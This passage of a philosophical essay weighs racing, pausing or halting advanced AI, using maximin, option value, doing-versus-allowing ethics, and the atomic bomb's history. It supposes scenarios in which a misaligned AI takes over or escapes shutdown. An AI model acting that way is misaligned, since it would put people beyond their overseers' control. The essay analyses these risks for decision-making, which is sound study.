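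How takeover ranks against extinction also affects which option other rules favour. With both catastrophes at 0, leximin favours the halt because it has only one 0 in its row. Minimax regret also favours the halt, whose maximum regret is 90, compared with 95 for each of the other options. If takeover scores 10 and extinction 0, both rules favour Race. The option favoured by minimax regret changes once takeover scores more than 5.

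The maximin case for racing holds only if nothing else can kill everyone before the AI arrives. Even the fastest developer needs time to finish. Let S8 be a state in which a pandemic or a war causes extinction during that time, whatever the developer does. All three options score 0 in S8, so they tie again. Excluding S8 while keeping S4 seems hard to justify, since a pandemic that can strike during a pause can presumably also strike during a race.

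S8 does not affect the case for the halt. If extinction scores 10 and takeover scores 0, all three options score 10 in S8, and the halt still has the best worst case. However, someone may cheat during the halt, or build again before alignment is ready. If this leads to a takeover in even one state, the halt's worst score falls to 0, which restores the tie.

A developer can avoid both problems by minimising the chance of the worse catastrophe, rather than considering only whether it is possible. Suppose p2, p3, p4 and p8 are the probabilities of states S2, S3, S4 and S8, and c is the chance that a takeover follows the halt. If we ignore takeovers that would happen whatever the developer chose, the chance of takeover is p2 + p3 for Race, p3 for Pause and c for the halt. If takeover is worse, Pause therefore ranks above Race, which maximin could never show, and the halt ranks first if c is smaller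 than p3. The chance of extinction is p8 for Race and p4 + p8 for the other two, so if extinction is worse, Race ranks first even though S8 is possible. But this rule gives the worse catastrophe strict priority, which is hard to defend if the two are nearly as bad as each other.

When the developer weighs probability and severity together, a small difference in severity between the catastrophes rarely matters, but a large one can. Suppose S1 to S4 have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%. If both catastrophes score 0, the expected score is 63.5 for the halt, 49 for Race and 48 for Pause. Raising takeover's score to 10 adds only 5 points to Race. Race beats the halt once takeover scores more than 29, so Christiano's guess of 25% would be slightly too low and Barnett's view would be well above the threshold.

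However, anyone who gives takeover such a high score because of a vast AI civilisation should also reconsider the halt's score of 40 in S1, since a delay of a few decades matters very little over billions of years. If the halt scored 99 in S1, takeover would have to score more than 76 to favour racing. Barnett can reply that when the AI's future and the human one are equally good, only the lives of people alive now remain at stake, and they would lose a great deal from decades of delay. But those people could also die in a takeover, and he accepts that delay makes sense for anyone who thinks AI is very likely to kill them.

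## Reversible and irreversible catastrophes

One argument for pausing is that a developer can lift a pause later, whereas it may be impossible to recall a superintelligence after its release. This difference in reversibility applies to the decisions but not to their outcomes. In S4, the developer could have lifted its pause on any day before the pandemic, but the pause still ends in extinction. In S1, racing leads to a release that cannot be undone, but nobody regrets it.

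The chance of recovering from an outcome affects how bad that outcome is, while the chance of reversing a decision affects how much use the developer can make of anything it learns later.

### Chances of recovery

Existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition. If people rebuilt civilisation a thousand years after a nuclear war, the war would not have been an existential catastrophe. A yes-or-no test of reversibility therefore cannot rank existential catastrophes. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts them by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world where civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that never ends.

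People living through a disaster may be unable to tell whether it is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if a regime used AI to take over the world, there would always be some chance that its rule would be short-lived, however permanent it looked. She also imagines the opposite case, in which AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow but only the dictators' inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps reasonably hoping for freedom until the end of history.

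In one of her proposals, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where immediate extinction would destroy all of it. She thinks that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that recovery restores all the value and that without recovery all of it is lost. An event that leaves a chance r of recovery then destroys a fraction 1 − r of the expected value. A collapse of civilisation with a 40% chance of recovery destroys 60%, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%.

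This measure can rank catastrophes. Extinction leaves humans no chance of recovery, although another intelligent species might evolve. A collapse could leave a good chance, unless it also ruined the environment, as in an example Ord gave the Los Angeles Review of Books. The survivors of a takeover would probably have very little chance against a superintelligence. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, which leaves a 75% chance of survivors. If they had a 4% chance of regaining control, the overall chance of recovery would be 3%.

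That would make extinction slightly worse than takeover, which is enough for maximin to favour racing in the example table. But it would be strange to choose based on a 3% chance of recovery, since that leaves out how the survivors would live in the other cases and what the AI would do with the universe.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns against treating irreversibility as important in itself. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but needs no special precaution. On one interpretation he considers, irreversibility is part of what makes a harm serious. If the score for a takeover already reflects how unlikely recovery is, lowering it again for irreversibility would count the same loss twice.

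Sunstein allows that the extinction of a species differs in kind from a loss of money, and the same could be said of human extinction. Some people may therefore feel that a score leaves something out. But Sunstein adds that being different in kind does not make something infinitely valuable, so the difference does not justify strict priority.

### A pause that never ends

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed four classes of catastrophe. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that technology could provide. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the opportunity, as it might after a takeover with survivors. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity makes a good start but later spoils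 it.

A comfortable civilisation could stagnate permanently without collapsing. If technological maturity requires advanced AI, a pause that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even without a rival or a pandemic. This outcome fits Ord's classes less easily, because a comfortable world without advanced AI has not collapsed and few of its inhabitants would call it a dystopia. Ord does, however, allow for dystopias that people want.

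Whether permanent stagnation is a catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential requires advanced AI. If narrower and more controllable systems could provide nearly all the benefits, a permanent ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little. The loss would also be smaller if MacAskill is right that a happy society confined to the solar system could achieve much of what matters. For people alive now, stagnating in comfort is plainly better than being killed.

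A long pause would lose far less than a permanent one. *The precipice* puts the loss from each year's delay in reaching other galaxies, which are receding from us, at about one part in five billion. By that measure, a 50-year pause loses one part in 100 million of humanity's potential. If the pause also had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause would lose nearly all of that potential, the expected loss from that chance would be about 100 times the loss from the delay.

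The danger of permanent stagnation comes mostly from a worldwide halt, since other developers can carry on during a unilateral pause. It also poses a problem for Kavka's principle of minimising the total probability of disaster. If permanent stagnation counts as a disaster, raising its probability by one percentage point cancels a one-point reduction in the probability of a takeover that kills everyone. Anyone who finds that absurd must either deny that stagnation is a disaster in this sense or stop treating all disasters alike.

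### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* how the reversibility of a decision can matter even to someone who is not especially cautious. In their example, the authorities choose whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot restore the forest once it has been logged.

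Some invented figures for two periods illustrate the argument. Logging now brings in 10 in the first period, and the cleared land is worth 50 in the second. Preserving the forest brings in nothing in the first period. In the second, the forest has a 40% chance of turning out to be worth 100 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing.

| Plan | Forest worth 100 (40%) | Forest worth nothing (60%) | Expected total |
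|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Preserve, then choose without learning more | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Preserve, then choose after learning the forest's worth | 100 | 50 | 70 |

If the authorities learn nothing in the meantime, they will log the forest in the second period anyway, because its expected worth is only 40 and the cleared land is worth 50. Waiting just loses them 10, so they should log now. If they will learn the forest's true worth before the second period, waiting is better, because they can keep the forest if it is valuable and log it otherwise.

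Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let F be the second-period value of the forest and L that of the cleared land. The option value of preserving the forest is

E[max(F, L)] − max(E[F], E[L]),

where E means the expected value. Here it is 70 − 50 = 20, which is more than the 10 lost by waiting. It can never be negative, because someone with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it. It can be zero, though. If the forest could be worth at most 45, the authorities would log it whatever they learned, and there would be no point in waiting to find out.

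Maximin does not account for this value, just as it did not with Savage's ladder. Under this rule, the authorities would cut down the trees, because logging now guarantees 60 and preserving the forest might bring only 50.

### Precautions that cannot be undone

Sunstein uses this reasoning to support a rule he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators facing an irreversible loss of uncertain timing, size and likelihood should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. He cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions buy an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. If warming turns out to be mild, the money spent on the cuts will have bought an option that nobody uses.

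But precautions can be irreversible too. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead to more nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own, and nobody can recover money already spent on new equipment. The OECD cites fishing fleets as an example of investment with only one use. Sunstein concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and quotes Fisher's admission that we cannot tell from option value in the abstract whether to cut emissions sooner or later. Sunstein himself thinks the permanent losses from climate change are large enough to justify the permanent costs of preventing it.

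Politics can also make a precaution hard to abandon. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility are often a stronger reason against strict environmental policy than irreversible damage is for it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could have the same problem. It would need inspectors, courts and treaties, and the governments that created them might struggle to agree that the danger had passed. A ban with no stated conditions for lifting it would be especially likely to stay in place longer than needed.

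A unilateral pause is much easier to lift, but lifting it does not undo its effects. The developer can restart its computers the next morning, but it cannot recover a lead of a few months if a rival has overtaken it, or undo a rival's takeover or a fatal pandemic that happened in the meantime. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes his principle as paying a premium "to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in, but a unilateral pause freezes only one developer.

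Racing keeps some options open for a while. A developer can delete a model it has trained or withdraw a product, provided that the system is too weak to resist and nobody else has a copy. Racing becomes irreversible when the developer releases a system that nobody can shut down, or when such a system escapes. The developer may recognise that point only after passing it. If it could reliably see the point coming, it could race until just before it and pause there, with a more advanced system to study.

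### When a pause keeps the option open

The example table takes for granted that the developer learns what it needs during the pause. In S2 Pause scores 80 because the extra time leads to safe AI. Now let c be the chance that the developer learns enough to recognise the fault and fix it. If it doesn't, it cannot tell S1 from S2, and we can suppose that it eventually releases the same system. In S2 that leads to a takeover and scores 0. Pause then has the higher expected score when

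80 × c × p2 > 30 × p1 + 90 × p4.

Suppose the probabilities of S1 to S4 are 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%. If the developer is sure to learn enough, pausing scores 56 and racing 44.5. If it learns nothing, pausing scores 28. Pausing is better when c, the probability that the developer learns enough, is above about 59%.

A developer that has learned nothing could also decide never to release its system. Suppose this leads to a comfortable world without advanced AI, which scores 50 in both S1 and S2. Pausing is then better when c is above about 38%. So the less bad one thinks permanent stagnation is, the less one needs to learn from a pause to justify it.

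Competition reduces the option's value when a rival overtakes the developer before it can use what it has learned, which turns S2 into S3. Even with c at 100%, pausing loses its advantage if rivals shift more than about 14 of S2's 35 percentage points to S3. Rivals may also make the learning useless without overtaking the developer. Fisher notes that information has value only if the chooser is still free to act on it. A developer that discovers a serious fault when a competitor is a month behind may release its system anyway, in which case it gains nothing from the pause.

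The best time to launch also depends on how fast safety research progresses. Bostrom's timing model favours launching early when progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are best at intermediate speeds. He also mentions a simpler 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, only as fast as the background danger accumulates. For example, another year's research that would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, is worth waiting for if the chance of a fatal disaster during that year is 1%, but not if it is 3%.

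Slow learning doesn't always favour racing. In Bostrom's model, if the risk from AI is extremely high and safety work makes almost no difference, the best choice is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic enough to have reason to oppose a launch even if nobody learns anything during a pause. Option value matters more to people who are unsure whether racing would work and expect to find out.

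For them, the case for pausing is strongest when research is producing tests that could change the decision, the developer has enough of a lead to finish them, and there is a credible way to end the pause. A pause has little option value if there is no research plan, however easy the pause is to lift, or if a rival is likely to release its own system before the results come in.

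## Causing a catastrophe, allowing one, or leaving it to a rival

In S3 a takeover happens whether the developer races or pauses, and the example table scores it 0 in both rows. But the developer's own AI takes over if it races, and a rival's does if it pauses. Many people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to let someone else cause an equal one. If they are right, the two takeovers should get different scores, and Pause may rank above Race instead of tying with it.

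### Doing harm and allowing it

Someone who pushes a man's head under water does harm, while someone who stands by as he drowns allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to define the difference. For Philippa Foot, people do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped a sequence, or fail to stop it themselves. For Warren Quinn, the difference depends on whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. That action can be an object's. If a passenger could stop a train but lets it run over someone because he wants to reach his destination, Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, since the train is acting for him.

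Foot and Quinn both hold that the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped. Fiona Woollard supports this by arguing that our bodies would not really belong to us if others could freely impose harm on them, or if we always had to use them to help others. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Woollard (2024) also considers the distinction between doing and allowing harm central to how we understand our own agency.

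In philosophy, a constraint is a rule against doing harm that can forbid an act even when more people would suffer if no one did it. *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) defines constraints as rules that prohibit an action even when it is the only way to prevent more actions of the same kind. In an example from *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a constraint against killing forbids someone to kill one person, even though that is the only way to stop five others from each committing a murder.

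The reason behind a constraint against killing is agent-relative, because it gives each person the aim of not killing rather than giving everyone the shared aim of reducing the number of killings. Two people can therefore rank the same outcomes differently. For example, the developer and its rival would each rather the other's AI took over than their own.

### The argument for pausing

The argument from this distinction runs as follows.

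1. If the developer races, its AI may take over, and the developer will then have done the harm.
2. If it pauses, the worst it can do is allow a catastrophe that a rival causes or nature brings.
3. For the developer, doing a harm is worse than allowing an equal one.
4. Apart from who causes them, the worst outcomes of racing and pausing are equally bad.
5. The developer should therefore pause.

Suppose a takeover by the developer's own AI scores −10, while every other catastrophe still scores 0.

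| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | −10 | −10 | 90 | −10 |
| Pause | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now favours Pause. Ranking takeover against extinction could not produce this result, because it gave both options the same score in S3. Leximin also favours Pause, however finely one divides the states. The options tie under minimax regret, each with a largest regret of 90, but Pause does better if the penalty for causing a takeover is more than 10.

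Premise 4 is needed because the penalty must outweigh any difference between the catastrophes themselves. If extinction by pandemic scored −20, maximin would favour Race again. But when the catastrophes are equally bad, a penalty of a hundredth of a point is enough. Maximin would then require the developer to pause because of a slight preference about who causes a takeover in S3, even though racing saves everyone in S4.

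### Whether the developer does the harm

A misaligned AI that takes over acts against its developer's wishes, so the developer might say the AI caused the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal link between the first person and the harm. If someone drops a match and a passer-by deliberately pours petrol on the small fire, the passer-by has caused the blaze. Quinn similarly suggested exempting remote harms that are more directly traceable to other people's wrongdoing.

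An AI is probably not a person who can do wrong in this sense. Even if it is, the excuse is weak when the developer could foresee what would happen. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will freely decide to murder civilians with them, and will buy from a less scrupulous competitor if the trader refuses. MacAskill and Mogensen think the trader should refuse anyway. Foot noted that having someone killed is not strictly killing them, but seems morally the same.

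The arms trader also cannot defend the sale by saying that the murders would have happened without it. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Hans's willingness to do it does not make Franz less guilty. Likewise, a developer whose AI takes over in S3 has done the harm, even though a rival would otherwise have done it. So the first premise looks fairly secure.

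### "If we don't, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered whether guilt of this kind should affect the decision. His main example is a scientist who is offered a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

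Glover judges actions by their consequences, and he thinks "someone else will" often fails as a justification even by that standard. The scientist who refuses could do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him may not have been planning to. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues. Small effects can grow in what Glover calls a spiral, as in a run on a currency, where each fall in the number of buyers weakens confidence and drives away more of them.

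We also shouldn't ignore a contribution because it is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take the villagers' lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

These points apply strongly to a leading AI developer. Glover says an obscure scientist's refusal may change nothing, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier developer is closer to Russell, and if it races, it may start a spiral in which others speed up to keep pace. Even if its pause only delays the takeover in S3 by a year, about eight billion people get another year of life or freedom.

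Sometimes, though, refusing really makes no difference. Glover rejects deciding such cases by asking what would happen if everyone refused, because that test can make things worse. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did. This is a fair warning about a unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply to a verified halt, where the others stop too.

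Glover also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover thinks someone who follows this principle when doing so leaves others worse off is too concerned with their own moral purity. He says we can admire such people without thinking they always make the right decision.

Glover is mainly arguing against the philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's best-known example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that Jim should accept, though he did not say Jim should refuse. He argued that Jim's horror at killing is part of his moral outlook, and that Jim loses his integrity if he treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to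 weigh against the other consequences. Glover replies that people can examine their feelings and set some aside without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist who still feels guilty about missing church can set that guilt aside.

S3 is a much easier case than Jim's. Jim saves nineteen people by shooting one, but racing in S3 saves nobody, so even someone who is sure that Jim should shoot has no reason to race in S3. The argument that someone else will race anyway shows at most that racing in S3 is no worse than pausing. Advocates of racing need the stronger claim that someone else will do it worse. That claim is about S5, where the developer succeeds and a careless rival would not, and it needs evidence of both. Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, builds the claim into his definition of a race in *Principles for the AGI Race*, where one party justifies an otherwise harmful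 act on the grounds that its own victory would be better for the world than a rival's. He wants developers to check how close their rivals are and how bad it would be if they won.

Glover accepts that it is unfair to stop pushing a car that others are pushing, because they then have to push harder, but he sees nothing unfair in skipping an election whose result is certain. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody else has to do more. A developer that races while relying on others' restraint could be acting unfairly in this sense. And if every developer builds the dangerous system because it expects someone else to, that expectation will come true.

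### What a pause can lead to

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a pause usually ends with the developer building AI. Let S9 be a state in which alignment fails even after the pause, and no rival builds first. Whether or not the developer pauses, its own AI then takes over, so both options score −10 and maximin ties again. A developer can be sure of never causing a takeover only if it never builds the AI. Pausing may still make it less likely that the developer causes one, but maximin doesn't take probabilities into account.

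The developer may also have already helped the rival by publishing research or training people who now work there. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Staying silent seems worse than merely allowing a death, though it is not quite a new act of killing. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn the drinker even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not run over an innocent person on the way, even to save five people who are about to drink the tea.

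By analogy, a developer that helped create its rival has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent that rival from taking over. This duty doesn't necessarily permit the developer to race, because racing endangers people too. Sharing safety research or warning governments may be a better way to meet the duty.

Racing might provoke the takeover it is meant to prevent. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but is more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners on safety. If a rival builds carelessly because the developer frightened it into hurrying, its decision is less free than if it would have done so anyway. By Hart and Honoré's standard, the developer then has a larger share in the result.

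### When stopping someone else is the harmful act

A developer that stops its own work withdraws help it might have given, whereas a government that stops other people's work takes away help that was never its own. McMahan, whose argument for nuclear disarmament appeared earlier, thinks this difference matters. In one of his cases, a firefighter puts a net under someone falling from a burning building, and an enemy removes it. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to send a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and he cancels the payment. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the person, while the man only allows the villagers to die. In his view, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if they also provided the protection, and if it either isn't working yet or still needs more from them.

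In S4, a developer that pauses allows the pandemic to kill everyone, but a government that forces the developer to pause may do something worse. The philosopher Matthew Hanser would say the government prevents people from being saved. He thinks this is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if what the victims need belongs to someone else, as the AI belongs to the developer. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removing a barrier to harm between doing harm and allowing it.

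Awkwardly, the same distinction implies that a private developer should stop but that the government should not force it to. If the government lets the developer race, the government only allows the takeover in S2. If it forces a pause, it blocks a rescue in S4. Suppose blocking a rescue scores −5 and allowing a catastrophe scores 0. The government's worst score is then 0 if it permits the race and −5 if it forces the pause, so under maximin it should permit the race. An agreed halt avoids the problem if every developer willingly withdraws its own work, but not if the parties use force against one that refuses.

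Governments also have duties to protect people, which weakens premise 3. Letting one's own children starve is as appalling as many killings. A government that lets a company or a foreign rival destroy its people likewise fails them in a way that a stranger could not. If allowing a takeover is a serious failure, the government no longer has an excuse for permitting the race.

Duties to protect don't usually permit harming others. A father's duty to feed his children, for example, doesn't allow him to kill his neighbour for food. The same limit applies when someone uses a government's duty to protect its citizens to argue for a national race against a foreign rival, because the race endangers people in every other country as well as those citizens.

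### Small risks of doing great harm

Every driver takes a small risk of killing someone, but hardly anyone thinks driving is wrong. Perhaps the constraint against doing harm covers only acts that are likely to cause harm. If so, it would not apply to a developer that put its own chance of causing an AI takeover at 1%.

MacAskill and Mogensen show why no fixed probability threshold can determine which risks we may ignore. Suppose there were such a threshold, and pressing a button had a slightly smaller chance than that of killing one person. If you then learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. The more harm an act could do, the smaller the risk has to be before we can ignore it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so it is hard to see how the low probability could excuse racing. Saunders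 would allow significant risks to others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and suggests that the benefits might need to be ten times the harms.

But if even tiny risks count, the constraint seems to forbid nearly everything. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the paralysis argument. They start from Parfit's point that changing when people conceive changes who is born. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Different people are then born, and they cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. Over the centuries, a single trip may lead to many deaths and save about as many lives.

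These effects may roughly cancel out for someone who counts only consequences, but not for someone who thinks doing harm matters more than providing a benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar, where a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. Most people who accept a constraint against doing harm would refuse to roll. If going to the supermarket is like rolling the dice, they should stay at home and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and see it as a problem for the constraint.

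The conclusion resembles the objection that precaution forbids every option, except that here doing nothing is supposed to be safe. But a developer that pauses AI still acts. It moves staff to other projects, negotiates with governments and changes what millions of people do each day, all of which will alter who is born. If unforeseeable harms count as things the developer does, pausing also does harm on an enormous scale, and premise 2 is false.

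Charlotte Unruh argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when, given what we know beforehand, the act does not increase anyone's risk of harm. A trip to the supermarket meets this condition because, as far as anyone can tell, it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them.

Suppose every catastrophe kills everyone. Racing then puts people at greater risk only if S2 is likelier than S4, which is the same comparison Kavka's principle uses. If S4 is likelier, racing increases nobody's risk, so on this view the fact that the developer would cause the takeover gives it no extra reason to pause. If S2 is likelier, the extra reason applies, but pausing was already the safer option. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore never changes which option Kavka's principle favours, though it can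 strengthen the case for pausing when ordinary benefits also count.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the constraint against causing harm can still apply when breaking it would improve everyone's odds. They imagine a town that could buy an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in the town would be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would be wrong. Anyone who agrees has reason to be wary of the claim that racing to build AI is acceptable because it lowers everyone's overall risk of death.

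Their own way to avoid paralysis is to aim at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The good people are trying to do is then on the same scale as the harm they might unknowingly cause. This doesn't help the developer choose, because supporters of racing and supporters of pausing both say they are reducing that risk.

### Ranking outcomes or ruling out options

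There are two ways to account for agency in the decision. One is to include it in the outcomes, as with the score of −10. MacAskill and Mogensen, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, describe each outcome with everything that matters morally, such as who killed whom, and then rank the outcomes from the chooser's point of view. They also weight the outcomes by probability, which maximin does not do.

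Once the scenarios have probabilities, the size of the penalty for causing a catastrophe matters. Suppose S2, S3 and S4 have probabilities of 3%, 5% and 10%, and consider only the catastrophes. The chance of one is 8% if the developer races and 15% if it pauses. If a catastrophe that the developer causes counts twice as much as one it allows, racing counts as 16% and pausing as 15%, so the developer should pause. It would then nearly double the chance of catastrophe to avoid being the cause. This result depends on the doubling in S3, where a takeover happens whether the developer races or pauses. Without that doubling, racing would count as 11%. Glover's complaint about clean hands seems right here.

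The other way is to leave the scores alone and treat agency as a limit on which options the developer may choose. This fits Quinn's view better, because he thought that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, not that it makes the outcome worse. He compared it to the right to privacy. The police can enter a home without permission for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen in doing so, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less wrong than one by a citizen. Similarly, eight billion deaths are equally bad whoever causes them, but a developer may need a much stronger reason to cause them than to fail to prevent them.

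On this approach, the developer first removes the forbidden options and then applies maximin to the rest. If racing is forbidden, only Pause is left in the example table, so there is nothing for maximin to compare. If a verified halt is also available, Pause and the halt both have a worst case of 0, because of the rival in S3 and the pandemic in S4.

The difficult step is deciding which options to remove. A rule against every option that might make the developer the cause of a takeover would remove Race and, because of S9, Pause, leaving only never building AI. A more moderate rule allows harm for a large enough benefit. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* defends such a rule, under which one may not kill one person to save three but may kill one to save billions. If the benefit had to be ten times the harm, and S2 had a probability of 1%, racing would be permissible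 only if S4 had a probability of at least 10%, or more if the takeover in S3 also counted against racing. The developer would need those probabilities before it could list the options for maximin to rank.

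## Building the atomic bomb before Germany

The scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb faced a choice much like the one between Race and Pause. Building the bomb was dangerous, and leaving it to Germany seemed at least as dangerous. They couldn't say how likely either danger was, and they chose to race. We now know what Germany was doing, but to judge their decision fairly we have to start from what they knew at the time.

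### The fear of a German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, realised that uranium might sustain one and that German scientists could reach the same conclusion. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. According to the US Department of Energy, Einstein told Roosevelt that research on uranium chain reactions made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable. He believed that the German government was supporting this research and urged the American government to support it too.

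In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Many physicists had assumed that it would need tons of uranium, so the danger now looked much closer. Frisch and Peierls admitted in their memorandum to the British government that they had no information about a German bomb project. But physicists had already published all the relevant theory, so Germany could well have one. No shelter would protect people from such a weapon, and they thought the best reply was a threat to retaliate in kind. They therefore argued for starting at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

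Germany had a uranium research programme, so the fear was reasonable. But in June 1942, after Werner Heisenberg and other physicists briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, the German leadership decided against a large effort to build a bomb. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that the scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war, and that the money went to the V-2 rocket instead. The Allies did not know this, and the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was then growing into an industrial undertaking that took about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year.

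### The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere

That summer a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out the theory of the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan.

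Accounts differ on the date of their meeting, but the evidence for 1942 is stronger than for 1943. Nautilus puts it in July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled from Los Alamos. But in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, agrees that it happened in 1942. HistoryNet dates the start of the Berkeley meetings to the second week of July 1942, and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley that summer. So the two men probably discussed whether to risk the planet only weeks after Germany had decided not to race them to the bomb.

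Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck how he had reacted, and she published his account in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes another passage from the article, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

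The first of these standards gives strict priority to avoiding extinction, while the second allows a trade-off. If Compton was weighing expected losses, his limit of three in a million means he considered the end of the world about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

Compton probably never set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The remark about the Nazis is also in the memoir, so it probably reflects his view. But the condition he gives there is stricter than the one Buck reported, because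 he wanted a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. Horgan's article also misstates the limit as one in three million.

The best-known calculation is in report LA-602, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the atmosphere can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen fusion supplies the energy, and the main loss is through X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough and that every reaction releases the most energy possible.

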